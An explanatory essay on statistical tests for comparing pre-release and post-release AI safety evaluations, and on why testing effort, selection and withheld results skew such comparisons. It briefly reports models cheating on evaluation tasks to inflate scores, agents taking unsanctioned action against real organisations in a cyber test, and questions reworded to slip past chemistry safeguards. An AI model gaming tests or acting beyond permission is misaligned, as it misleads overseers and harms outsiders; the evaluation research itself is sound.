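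Averaging over repeated attempts removes another kind of noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), combining pairing with averaging can reduce the standard error of the difference between two models to 1 or 2 points.

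Neither method removes differences between the testers. If post-release testers usually have more time or better scaffolds, that advantage biases the results in one direction, and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce the bias.

### Using the size of the differences

The sign test treats a one-point difference and a fifteen-point difference alike. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon proposed in 1945, gives larger differences more weight. The researcher ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks separately for the positive and negative differences.

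Here are ten invented differences, with two possible patterns of direction. A plus marks a flattering difference.

| Size of difference (points) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Pattern A | − | − | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| Pattern B | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | − | − |

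Both patterns have eight flattering differences and two unflattering ones, so the sign test gives a p-value of 0.109 for each. In pattern A, the unflattering ranks add up to 1 + 2 = 3. If a fair coin decided each sign, all 1,024 possible sets of unflattering ranks would be equally likely, and only five of them add up to 3 or less: the empty set, {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2}. Doubling 5/1,024 gives a signed-rank p-value of about 0.01. In pattern B, the unflattering ranks add up to 19, and the signed-rank p-value is 0.43.

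The extra information usually makes the Wilcoxon test more powerful. If the differences follow a bell curve, the sign test needs about one and a half times as many pairs to match its power in large samples. When a few differences are enormous, the sign test can be better.

However, the Wilcoxon test requires differences whose sizes can be compared. A ten-point difference on a science quiz isn't obviously equivalent to one on a simulated network attack, and differences between written conclusions have no sizes to rank. The test also assumes that, under the null hypothesis, the differences are symmetric around zero. That assumption would fail if most early results were slightly harsher than later ones but a few were much milder, perhaps because a later tester had found a way to elicit a hidden ability. The Wilcoxon test is therefore suited to exact pairs, and the sign test to looser ones.

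### When a tester either finds something or doesn't

Many safety findings are simply yes or no. A tester finds a universal jailbreak, for example, or fails to find one. The psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced the standard test for such pairs in 1947. Suppose there are 60 pairs, each covering one model and one kind of hazard that both testers looked for:

| | Post-release tester found it | Post-release tester didn't |
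| --- | --- | --- |
| **Pre-release tester found it** | 22 | 3 |
| **Pre-release tester didn't** | 13 | 22 |

The 44 pairs that agree are excluded. Of the 16 that remain, 13 favour the developer, because the pre-release tester missed a hazard that the later tester found, and 3 show the reverse. McNemar's statistic is (13 − 3)² / (13 + 3) = 6.25, which gives a p-value of about 0.012. The exact version of the test is a sign test on 13 of 16, which gives a p-value of 0.021.

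Pairing affects the result. Pre-release testers found 25 hazards in 60 attempts and post-release testers found 35. An ordinary comparison of those two proportions, which ignores the pairing, gives a p-value of about 0.07.

Different versions of McNemar's test can also give different answers about whether a result is significant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children examined for a lung problem before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children had it only afterwards and one had it only before. The original test gives a p-value of 0.034 and the exact test 0.070. The exact test is too strict on average, with a false-positive rate of about 2% across the paper's 9,595 calculated scenarios, well below the permitted 5%.

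They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. This gives 0.039 for the children and 0.013 for the 60 invented pairs. The mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. When the two rates of finding differed by 25 percentage points, it needed an average of 43 pairs for 80% power, instead of 49.

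Those scenarios fixed the total number of pairs and let the number of discordant pairs vary. If a study has exactly five discordant pairs, a 5 of 5 result is significant under the mid-p test, although five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 6.25% of the time. A researcher with very few discordant pairs should therefore use the exact test. In any case, the researcher must choose the test before seeing the results.

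All these tests can miss biases that point in opposite directions. Suppose testers soften their findings about one developer, so that 15 of 20 pairs favour it, and are unusually harsh on another, so that only 5 of 20 favour that one. The combined count is 20 of 40, an even split. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of how to audit medical AI agents for bias, simulated effects that alternated from case to case and found that McNemar's test could barely detect them. Separate counts for each developer would reveal the problem if each had enough pairs.

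### When pairs are not independent

The coin-flip calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but several pairs often concern the same model. If the pre-release tester of that model had a weak scaffold or an unusual checkpoint, all of the model's pairs may lean the same way. Pairs can also share a tester or a developer. Jiang, He and colleagues (2017), in *Wilcoxon Rank-Based Tests for Clustered Data with R Package clusrank*, warn that ignoring such dependence often makes p-values too small.

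A formula called the design effect measures the damage. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses it to plan trials in which whole groups of students, not individuals, receive a teaching method. For clusters of m observations each, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would carry the same information.

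A study might have 40 discordant pairs, 5 from each of 8 models, with a within-model correlation of 0.5. If flattering and unflattering pairs are equally common overall, two pairs from the same model point the same way 75% of the time, compared with 50% for independent pairs. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 40 pairs provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. With the same design effect, a study would need about 150 pairs from 30 models to match 50 independent pairs.

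The value of 0.5 is an assumption. In education, most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.2, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. At 0.2, the design effect would be 1.8, and the 40 pairs would be equivalent to about 22 independent pairs. A higher figure seems plausible here because all the pairs for one model may depend on the same checkpoint and the same rushed two weeks, whereas students in one class sit their own exams.

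Clustering can greatly increase standard errors in AI testing. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, cites work showing that standard errors can more than triple once the calculation accounts for repeated answers to the same question. The design effect is a ratio of squared standard errors, so a tripling corresponds to a design effect of 9. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study that found typical reported standard errors were 40 to 60% too small.

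### Flipping signs by whole clusters

Instead of guessing the correlation, a researcher can treat each cluster as one coin. Suppose the 40 pairs came out like this:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering pairs out of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| Flattering minus unflattering | +5 | +5 | +5 | +3 | +3 | +1 | −1 | −5 | +16 |

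An ordinary sign test on 28 of 40 pairs gives a p-value of 0.017, which looks like good evidence that the findings lean one way. The clustered version of the test follows.

1. Subtract the unflattering pairs from the flattering ones within each model, and add up the results. Here the total is 16.
2. Reverse the signs of whole models in every possible combination. With eight models there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, including the original.
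3. Work out the total for each combination, ignoring whether it is positive or negative.
4. The p-value is the share of combinations whose total is at least as large as the original one.

In this example, 50 of the 256 combinations give a total of 16 or more, so the p-value is 0.20. The apparent lean came mostly from three models whose pairs all pointed the same way, and tossing a coin once per model would often produce a lean this large.

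Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021) set out the general procedure, which also works for more complicated analyses, in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*. The clusters must be independent of one another and symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, but they don't have to be equally noisy. With more than about ten clusters, a random sample of about 1,000 combinations is enough. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar version of the Wilcoxon test, in which the researcher adds up the ranks within each cluster and flips the signs of those sums. They also describe a method that gives every cluster equal weight, which would stop one heavily tested model from dominating the result.

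The harder decision is what to use as a cluster. Flipping signs by model accounts for a bad checkpoint, but if one organisation tested most of the models, its habits could affect most of the clusters, which would then no longer be independent. Flipping by tester accounts for those habits, and flipping by developer accounts for anything one company does to all its testers, such as giving them too little time. Benchmarks can also form clusters. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) sorted 120 benchmarks into 60 families for one analysis, because related benchmarks may share questions or origins.

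*A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (2021) offers some help in choosing between small clusters, such as models, and larger ones, such as testers. The researcher checks whether the small clusters within a larger one share a direction more often than independent clusters would. If they do, the larger clusters are safer.

Using larger clusters also means having fewer of them, which limits how low the p-value can go. Cai and colleagues note that a test at the 5% level needs at least six clusters, for the same reason that a sign test needs at least six pairs. If the researcher flipped signs by tester, a hundred pairs from five testers could never produce a significant result, even if every pair favoured the developer. With only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as clusters, the lowest possible p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. Because there are so few pre-release testers, a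 study could collect many pairs and still provide little evidence about such testers in general.

### A real example: METR changes its software

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, includes a comparison that shows how misleading a naive count can be. METR was re-estimating its time horizons while switching its testing software from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source alternative from AISI. To see whether the software affected the results, it ran five models on its existing tasks under both systems. The average success rate was higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31.

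A sign test on 51 of 82 gives a p-value of about 0.035. Taken at face value, this means AI models perform better under Vivaria. But the 82 tasks aren't independent, because every task's average comes from the same five models. If one or two models happened to do better under Vivaria, they would shift the averages for many tasks in the same direction.

METR found that this had probably happened. When it compared the two systems one model at a time, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, and it attributed the surplus of tasks largely to them. It suspected that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the prompt wording. Only three individual tasks differed significantly, and the tasks with the largest differences had no obvious pattern.

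The surplus looks like much weaker evidence when the results are clustered by model. By METR's time-horizon estimates, three of the five models did better under Vivaria and two did better under Inspect, the most even split possible. Even a five-to-zero split would not have been significant. METR also ran three of the models on its newer set of tasks under both systems and found only very minor differences, with o3 now doing slightly better under Inspect. The comparison is decent evidence about two models but very little about how the software affects models in general.

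### A direction without a cause

METR had no developer to please by favouring either system, yet the naive count showed a significant difference in favour of one. Better statistics would have prevented that mistake, but they can't show what causes a real difference.

The first sign test had this problem. In 1710 the physician John Arbuthnot looked at London's birth records and found more boys than girls in each of 82 years. If each year were equally likely to have more boys or more girls, the probability of this would be 1 in 2⁸², so Arbuthnot rejected chance and credited divine providence. Nicholas Bernoulli soon showed that a fixed 18 in 35 chance of each baby being a boy would account for most of the variation from year to year. Arbuthnot's count was good evidence that more boys were born, but it couldn't show why.

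If the pre-release finding was more favourable to the developer in 40 of 50 independent discordant pairs, the p-value would be below 0.0001, and chance alone would be a very unlikely explanation. But the p-value would be the same whether the pre-release testers had softened their findings or had honestly reported everything they could find in ten days.

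## Why does extra testing time push the differences one way?

Most safety tests report the most that a tester managed to get out of a model, which is a lower bound on its ability. One break-in to a simulated network is enough to show that a model can do it, but a model that fails every time might succeed with different prompts, a different scaffold or more attempts. Safeguard tests work the same way, since a week of failed attacks doesn't prove that no jailbreak would work. More effort can raise the lower bound and seldom brings it down, so a tester with less time will tend to report less danger.

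When a low score makes the developer look good, a rushed pre-release tester therefore helps the developer unintentionally. The same rush would understate the model's ability on a selling point such as mathematics.

Under METR's 2024 guidelines for elicitation, the tester tries the model on a practice set of tasks and sorts its failures by how easily someone could fix them. Some failures are "spurious", such as when a bug cuts off the task instructions or the model submits its answer unchecked with plenty of its budget left. Others are "real", such as muddled reasoning about a difficult technical concept, and have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" fall in between, where a change that helps on one task may hurt on another.

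The tester then moves to a separate set of test tasks, fixes every spurious failure that turns up there, and leaves the real ones in the score. Each fix can turn a failure into a success. A tester who runs out of time will leave some spurious failures counted against the model. The guidelines treat a significant drop in the score after removing or rerunning attempts as a sign that somebody may be gaming the test. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method, but fixing spurious failures tends to raise the score whatever the details of the method.

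### A model of effort and discovery

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each attempt to find it succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The chance of finding it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of exposing a flaw. Even if both testers report their results accurately, a pre-release tester with time for 10 attempts finds the flaw 18% of the time, while a post-release tester who makes 100 attempts finds it 87% of the time.

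| Outcome | Calculation | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both find the flaw | 0.183 × 0.867 | 15.9% |
| Neither finds it | 0.817 × 0.133 | 10.8% |
| Only the post-release tester finds it | 0.817 × 0.867 | 70.9% |
| Only the pre-release tester finds it | 0.183 × 0.133 | 2.4% |

The testers disagree in 73.3% of pairs, and about 97% of those disagreements favour the developer. Twenty disagreements would typically split 19 to 1, which gives a p-value of 0.00004 on a sign test, even though nobody has softened any findings.

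The size of the tilt depends mainly on how unequal the two testers' efforts are:

| Chance per attempt | Pre-release attempts | Post-release attempts | Pairs that disagree | Share of those that flatter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 91% |
| 0.02 | 10 | 100 | 73% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 100 | 11% | nearly 100% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 100 | 40% | 79% |
| 0.02 | 10 | 20 | 39% | 69% |
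| 0.02 | 10 | 10 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 10 | 5 | 24% | 32% |

Very rare flaws and very obvious ones produce few disagreements, because both testers miss the first kind and both find the second. But the disagreements that remain still lean heavily one way. The algebra shows why. Write x for (1 − p)⁻¹⁰, which is always above 1. With ten times the attempts, the ratio of flattering to unflattering pairs is

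(x¹⁰ − 1) / (x − 1) = 1 + x + x² + … + x⁹.

The sum has ten terms, each at least 1, so the ratio is at least 10 to 1 however hard the flaw is to find. In general, if the later tester makes k times as many attempts, the ratio is at least k to 1. With twice as many attempts, at least two thirds of discordant pairs favour the developer.

That is enough to look like serious bias. Two honest testers with 50 and 100 attempts would produce almost exactly the 40-to-10 split that was so unlikely to arise by chance. A researcher would have to adjust for testing effort before accusing anyone of bias.

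By the same arithmetic, a short search that finds no flaw rules out little. If a flaw turned up on 26% of attempts, a tester would still miss it in ten tries about 5% of the time. So at the usual 95% confidence level, finding no flaw in ten attempts rules out only flaws that appear on more than about 26% of attempts. After 100 attempts with no flaw found, that limit drops to about 3%.

### When the tilt shrinks

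The calculation assumes that each attempt is equally likely to find the flaw, whichever tester makes it. A pre-release tester may have advantages that make each attempt more effective, such as a helpful-only model or a view of the model's unfiltered reasoning. Suppose these raise the chance per attempt from 0.02 to 0.1. Ten attempts then find the flaw 65% of the time, and the share of discordant pairs that favour the developer falls from 97% to 78%. If the chance rises to 0.2, the pre-release tester's ten attempts are more likely to find the flaw than the later tester's 100, and the share falls to 44%. The two testers are equally likely to find the flaw when the pre-release tester's chance per attempt is about 0.18, roughly nine times the later tester's.

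Real attempts also aren't independent. A tester can try the same bad idea a hundred times, so extra attempts help much less than they would if each were different. Suppose each tester has a 50% chance of choosing an approach that can work, and such an approach has a 0.04 chance of success per attempt. The average chance per attempt is still 0.02, but the later tester's success rate drops from 87% to 49%, because half the time all 100 attempts are useless. The flattering share falls to 83%.

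Noise has a similar effect on numerical scores. If the later tester's extra work adds 5 points on average, and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the later score will be higher about 88% of the time. If the extra work adds 1 point, the later score will be higher about 59% of the time, and it would take hundreds of pairs of scores to distinguish that from an even split. Some published scores are noisier than that. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, so a later tester whose better scaffold raised the true time horizon by a fifth might easily report a shorter one than METR did.

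The later tester also won't have the advantage in every pair. If three quarters of pairs have the 10-to-100 imbalance and the other quarter have it reversed, the share of differences that favour the developer falls to 73%.

### What extra effort buys

How steeply scores rise with effort depends on the kind of effort. Repeating attempts helps less than the simple model implies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

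Suppose the model succeeded half the time on each task in the mixed group. Its average success rate across all tasks would then be 50%. If a tester made six attempts at each task and counted it as solved if at least one worked, the score would rise to 66%. More attempts would barely raise it further, because repetition doesn't help with tasks that always fail. If the model had a 50% chance of solving every task, six attempts at each would have solved 98% of them.

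METR makes six attempts per task but reports the average, so additional attempts make its figure more precise without raising it. Repetition alone raises a score only when the tester reports the best of several attempts.

A model with a bigger budget of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes, can work longer on each attempt. In June 2025, METR plotted the time horizons of six DeepSeek and Qwen models against the tokens they had used, counting unfinished runs as failures. These curves rise or stay level, because a run that has already succeeded stays a success. METR allowed four of the models 2 million tokens per run and the other two 8 million, and it expected that a larger budget would help five of the six only a little. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B, for which an unreliable connection had made longer runs difficult.

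Other models have gained more from extra computing. When ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, for instance, the model scored 12 percentage points higher with the larger computing budget. ARC Prize used the same model and benchmark both times, so neither softened reporting nor a change of checkpoint could explain the gap.

A larger testing budget doesn't help if the model lacks the ability being tested. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a news roundup, describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the cost at which an AI agent becomes more expensive than a human on the same problem. METR gave six models up to $10,000 of computing each to speed up the training of a small language model. People had achieved gains of roughly 1% on this task, at about $2,500 per gain. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of 1 to 1.5%. On this task, a tester with a tenth of the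 budget would probably have reached the same conclusion about the two older models.

The scaffold can matter more than either. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. These gaps are large, since sampling error on the benchmark's 500 problems is about 2 points. They don't show how much an extra week of work would raise a score, because a tester might pick the best scaffold on the first day. But extra time lets a tester try several scaffolds and keep the one that works.

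Scores also depend on how the tester connects to the model. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, which tests how agents deal with simulated customers. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. A tester who doesn't know about such differences will understate what the model can do, and learning about them takes either time or help from the developer.

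Some of the gain from trying many scaffolds is illusory. If five scaffolds are equally good and each score has 2 points of independent noise, the highest score will be 2.3 points too high on average. METR's procedure guards against this by choosing the scaffold on the practice tasks and measuring on the others. Testers who skip that step will report more danger the more scaffolds they try, even if none is better than the rest.

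### How long pre-release testers get

METR says a time-horizon measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks, although the roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day. Staff spend the rest of the time connecting to the model, choosing and adjusting a scaffold, restarting runs when the software breaks, repairing faulty tasks, checking whether the model had enough tokens and having several people review suspected cheating. A model that isn't yet public also needs access controls, and its interface may behave in unfamiliar ways that staff have to debug.

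METR had ten business days to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, which would have left little room for anything beyond one such measurement. It ran a handful of tasks instead, called the evaluation preliminary, and said the work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in Anthropic's own policies. After its quick test of Claude Mythos 5, METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

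More testing time would not have solved every problem. METR's standard method gave an 11-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. METR relied instead on the long-run trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR considers its task suite unreliable above 16 hours, and a post-release tester using the same suite would have the same limit even with six months to test.

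Testers have complained about short testing periods for years. When METR examined OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, a few days' work on the scaffold substantially improved the model's performance as an agent. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR's access ended, and it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities. A commentator on METR's later o1 results inferred that 70% of the failures were spurious. A METR researcher replied that the category of spurious failures was broad, and that with earlier models a small amount of effort could fix only about half of them.

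Those two figures allow a rough estimate of how much fixes could raise a score. If a model fails 60 of 100 tasks, 42 of the failures would be spurious and 21 of those would be easy to fix. If every fix led to a success, the score would rise from 40% to 61%. The true gain would be smaller, since a model that gets past one obstacle may fail at the next.

The American and British government institutes also tested o1 before release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their findings preliminary and "a partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time". In April 2025 METR said that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds, and that it expected more elicitation to raise the scores (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). When a tester has warned that its scores are probably too low, a higher score from a later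 tester is what it predicted, so the difference is poor evidence that the first tester softened its findings in the developer's favour.

By July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. They often shared a single access point with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap. The article doesn't give the number of testers affected. The cuts were not universal, since METR got ten business days for two Anthropic models that September.

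Shortening the test window cuts testing time by a larger proportion than the window itself, because setup takes about as long either way. Suppose setup needs three days and the tester can then make ten attempts a day. A ten-day window leaves time for 70 attempts, and a four-day window leaves time for 10, so a 60% shorter window means 86% fewer attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of finding it at all falls from 76% to 18%.

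### Do post-release testers have more to spend?

The argument depends on post-release testers putting in more effort, and often they don't. After release, nobody can end a tester's access on a set date, but the extra time only helps testers who have the staff and computing to use it.

METR's June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models is a clear counterexample. METR spent roughly one workday on elicitation for each model, less than it had spent on some earlier ones, and warned that other scaffolds might get much better performance from them. One of the models, Qwen2-72B, had been public for more than a year. That appears to be one of the longest gaps between release and testing on METR's list, yet the test probably took among the least staff time. It still required substantial computing, with eight attempts at each of 131 tasks, or 1,048 runs per model.

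METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes the organisation's independent tests of released models as occasional. Some models never get one. In May 2026, METR's list of time horizons had no entry for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR attributed such gaps to limited capacity. Another tester's pre-release result for any of those three models could not then have been paired with a METR time horizon.

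Independent benchmark organisations also hurry, in their case because they want scores for a new model as soon as possible. According to Epoch AI, the companies hosting open-weight models are noticeably worse at serving them when they are new. Some hosts cut answers short or return nothing. In one case, the setting for how hard gpt-oss should reason was lost between OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosts, and the host, so the model performed the same at all three levels. A careless tester would record these faults as the model's failures, which would lower the post-release score. Epoch AI adds that such problems slow down academics and hobbyists most.

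Cost also limits what later testers can do. EquiStamp, a small evaluation company, considered building a harder hacking benchmark around unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that Russia and North Korea bid against him. An academic group might never be able to run such a test, even with unlimited time.

Pre-release testers, meanwhile, get help that is hard to buy. Besides the "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold and answers to a questionnaire. The scaffold guide could save days of trial and error. METR also got free tokens, while most post-release testers pay by the token.

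In a matched pair of tests, "time" can mean calendar days, staff days or the number of runs, and people tend to lump the three together. Two employees working full-time for ten business days put in 20 staff days. A lone academic who works on a model one day a week needs almost five months to match them. If a usage cap allows 40 runs a day, neither extra staff nor a bigger computing budget will produce more than 400 runs in ten days. A researcher who recorded only the dates of the two tests would miss these differences.

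Post-release testers do benefit from other people's work. Once a model is public, thousands of people work on prompts, scaffolds and jailbreaks for it, and many share what they learn. Outside scaffolds such as AIDE made o1-preview considerably better at coding after its release. Someone who tests a model six months after release can start with the best public scaffold and spend only a day on the work, so the later tester probably has the advantage in most pairs of tests run several months apart. When the second test came out in launch week, the pre-release tester may well have put in more work.

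Organisations can also return to a subject with more resources. METR (2026) set out observations from September 23 in its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, and referred readers to its later assessment of Anthropic for a broader understanding based on much more internal information. The summary appeared on November 9, almost seven weeks after the observations, so anyone who took the publication date as the end of testing would greatly overestimate how much time METR had used.

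### When more work makes a model look safer

More testing effort doesn't always make a model look more dangerous, because testers sometimes discover that a success wasn't genuine. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are the most dramatic example. A tester with no time to read the transcripts would have counted the cheating as success and reported more than 270 hours instead of 11. If only the pre-release tester had been that rushed, the developer would have looked worse before release than after.

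The size of this effect varies widely between models. In the DeepSeek and Qwen tests, METR's reviewers confirmed between 2 and 15 cheating attempts per model out of 1,048 runs, and none of those attempts earned full marks, so skipping the review would hardly have changed the results. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had run on that scaffold. The title of a November 2026 study by Kinniment and colleagues describes research-related abilities as "getting harder to measure".

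Stricter grading can lower scores as well. METR reports that AI agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when a program checks it against fixed tests. Checking for memorised answers can also lower scores, since a model that saw the solution during training hasn't shown that it could work it out. In its guidelines, METR asks testers for specific evidence of memorisation before they discard a high score, and collecting that evidence takes time.

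False alarms can weaken the tilt considerably if most models don't have the flaw. Suppose 20 out of 100 models have it, and each attempt on those models has the same 0.02 chance of finding it. Every attempt also has a 0.01 chance of producing something that looks like the flaw but isn't. The pre-release tester makes ten attempts and has no time to check the results. The post-release tester makes 100 and rules out every false alarm.

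Among the 20 flawed models, about 13 pairs favour the developer and fewer than one goes against it. Among the 80 sound models, the pre-release tester raises about eight false alarms, all of which make the developer look worse. Overall, only 61% of the discordant pairs favour the developer, compared with 97% in the original example, even though the later tester still makes ten times as many attempts.

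## What else makes early and late findings differ?

Comparing an early result with the harshest of several later ones makes early results look milder, even if all the testers are equally good, and the harshest results are the easiest to find. With one pre-release tester and k equally good later ones, each of the k + 1 testers is equally likely to have reported the most danger, so the early result is milder than the harshest later one with probability k / (k + 1).

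| Later testers | Chance that the early score is milder than the harshest later one | Average gap, if each score has 3 points of noise | Flattering share of discordant pairs, for a flaw that each tester finds 30% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 3.5 points | 92% |
| 20 | 95% | 5.6 points | over 99.9% |

If each model's early score is compared with the most severe score from five later testers, the later score would typically be more severe in about 17 of 20 pairs. A sign test would give a p-value of 0.003, even though nobody softened their findings or had extra time. The problem is worse for yes-or-no findings, because a single success among the later testers is enough to make the early tester look as if it missed something.

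A rule fixed in advance removes this bias if it suits the kind of finding. The median works well for scores, because with an odd number of equally good later testers, the early score falls below their median exactly half the time. For yes-or-no findings, the equivalent is a majority vote, which overcorrects. If each tester has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, a majority of five will find it only 16% of the time, so 69% of the pairs that disagree would go against the developer. Picking one later tester, either the first that qualifies or one drawn at random, is better because it makes the split even again.

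A fixed rule can't help when failed attempts go unrecorded. Thousands of people may try to jailbreak a model in its first month, and the few who succeed post about it. A jailbreak found that way is the best of all those attempts, so it shouldn't be paired with one organisation's early test.

### Results that nobody publishes

An academic who reruns a hacking test and gets an unremarkable score may not publish it. A developer may also keep a troubling pre-release result private to protect its own interests. Both omissions would make published pre-release findings look more favourable to the developer than post-release ones.

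Suppose two equally good testers, one working before release and one after, check 60 models for the same flaw. Both find it in 20 models, neither finds it in another 20, and each finds it alone in 10. If every result is published, the models on which they disagree split 10 to 10. If the later tester publishes every discovery but only half of its failures to find the flaw, five of the ten models where only the early tester found it drop out of the comparison. The split becomes 10 to 5, which makes early findings look more favourable to the developer. The split is also 10 to 5 if half of the early discoveries stay private instead, and 10 to 0, with a p-value of 0.002, if all of them do.

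A sign test can detect withholding here only because both testers sometimes miss things. If they agreed about every model, hiding early discoveries would remove only pairs that agree, which the test ignores. The count also doesn't show whether the tester or the developer withheld a result.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the work and what becomes public. Some early findings never exist because a tester doesn't get access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the model was the first from Anthropic that AISI did not get to test before release, though similar American organisations did. If developers tended to exclude the testers they expected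 to be harshest, the remaining pairs of early and late findings would lean in the developers' favour. ITPro connects Anthropic's decision with fears of protectionism, which would have no obvious effect on the direction of any difference.

Other gaps are harder to interpret. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Scheming research*, its page listing pre-release work. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on still unreleased models, but does not include the evaluations' findings.

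A METR policy should limit this kind of selection. Once a model is public, METR publishes any time-horizon estimate it can stand behind, whether it made the measurement to assess a risk or out of curiosity. It also warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record. METR still has to judge which estimates meet that standard, and those above 16 hours, the most its tasks can reliably measure, are the most likely to fail it. In May 2026 METR handled this by adding a warning on the day it listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

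### Allowing for missing pairs

A researcher who knows how many pairs are missing can work out how much they might matter. In a hypothetical sample, 28 of 40 discordant pairs (70%) favour the developer, and another 20 pairs have an unpublished result. If all the missing pairs went against the developer, the favourable share would be 28 of 60, or 47%. If they all favoured it, the share would be 48 of 60, or 80%. The full set of pairs could therefore show anything from a roughly even split to a very strong lean in the developer's favour.

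Those are the extremes, and many of the missing pairs would probably have been ties. If half were ties, the range would narrow to between 56% and 76%, which excludes an even split. But nobody has seen those results, so the share of ties is an assumption.

It may be more useful to ask how few missing pairs would make the finding non-significant. The 28 of 40 split has a p-value of 0.017. Adding two pairs that went against the developer raises it to 0.044, and adding a third raises it to 0.066. A researcher should therefore state next to the p-value that three such unpublished pairs would be enough.

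All of this requires a list of every test started, including those that yielded no findings. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators report what they lacked the information to assess, and that "insufficient evidence" count as a legitimate result, so that a company gains nothing by withholding access. They also propose that reports separate tests planned in advance from later exploration.

That separation matters because exploration also creates a worst-of-many problem. An early tester who tries fifty scenarios and highlights the most alarming one has picked the harshest of fifty noisy results. When someone reruns that scenario after release, the result will usually be milder, and the pair will count as a case where the early finding was less favourable to the developer.

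### What early testers can see

Pre-release testers often examine a more dangerous version of a model than the public gets. NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. AISI also tests under deliberately permissive conditions. Its *Incident Report*, about AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test, says such tests run with open internet access and some safety filters disabled.

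Work by Bowen and colleagues suggests how much safeguards can hide. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured dangerous chemistry knowledge with multiple-choice questions mild enough to get past the filters. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75% correctly. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that somebody building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with 50% of them, and o1 with fewer than 15%. A tester who only made requests of the public o1 would therefore have seen little of its knowledge. If another tester had used an unrestricted version before release, they could have seen nearly all of it, and the pre-release report would be the more alarming one.

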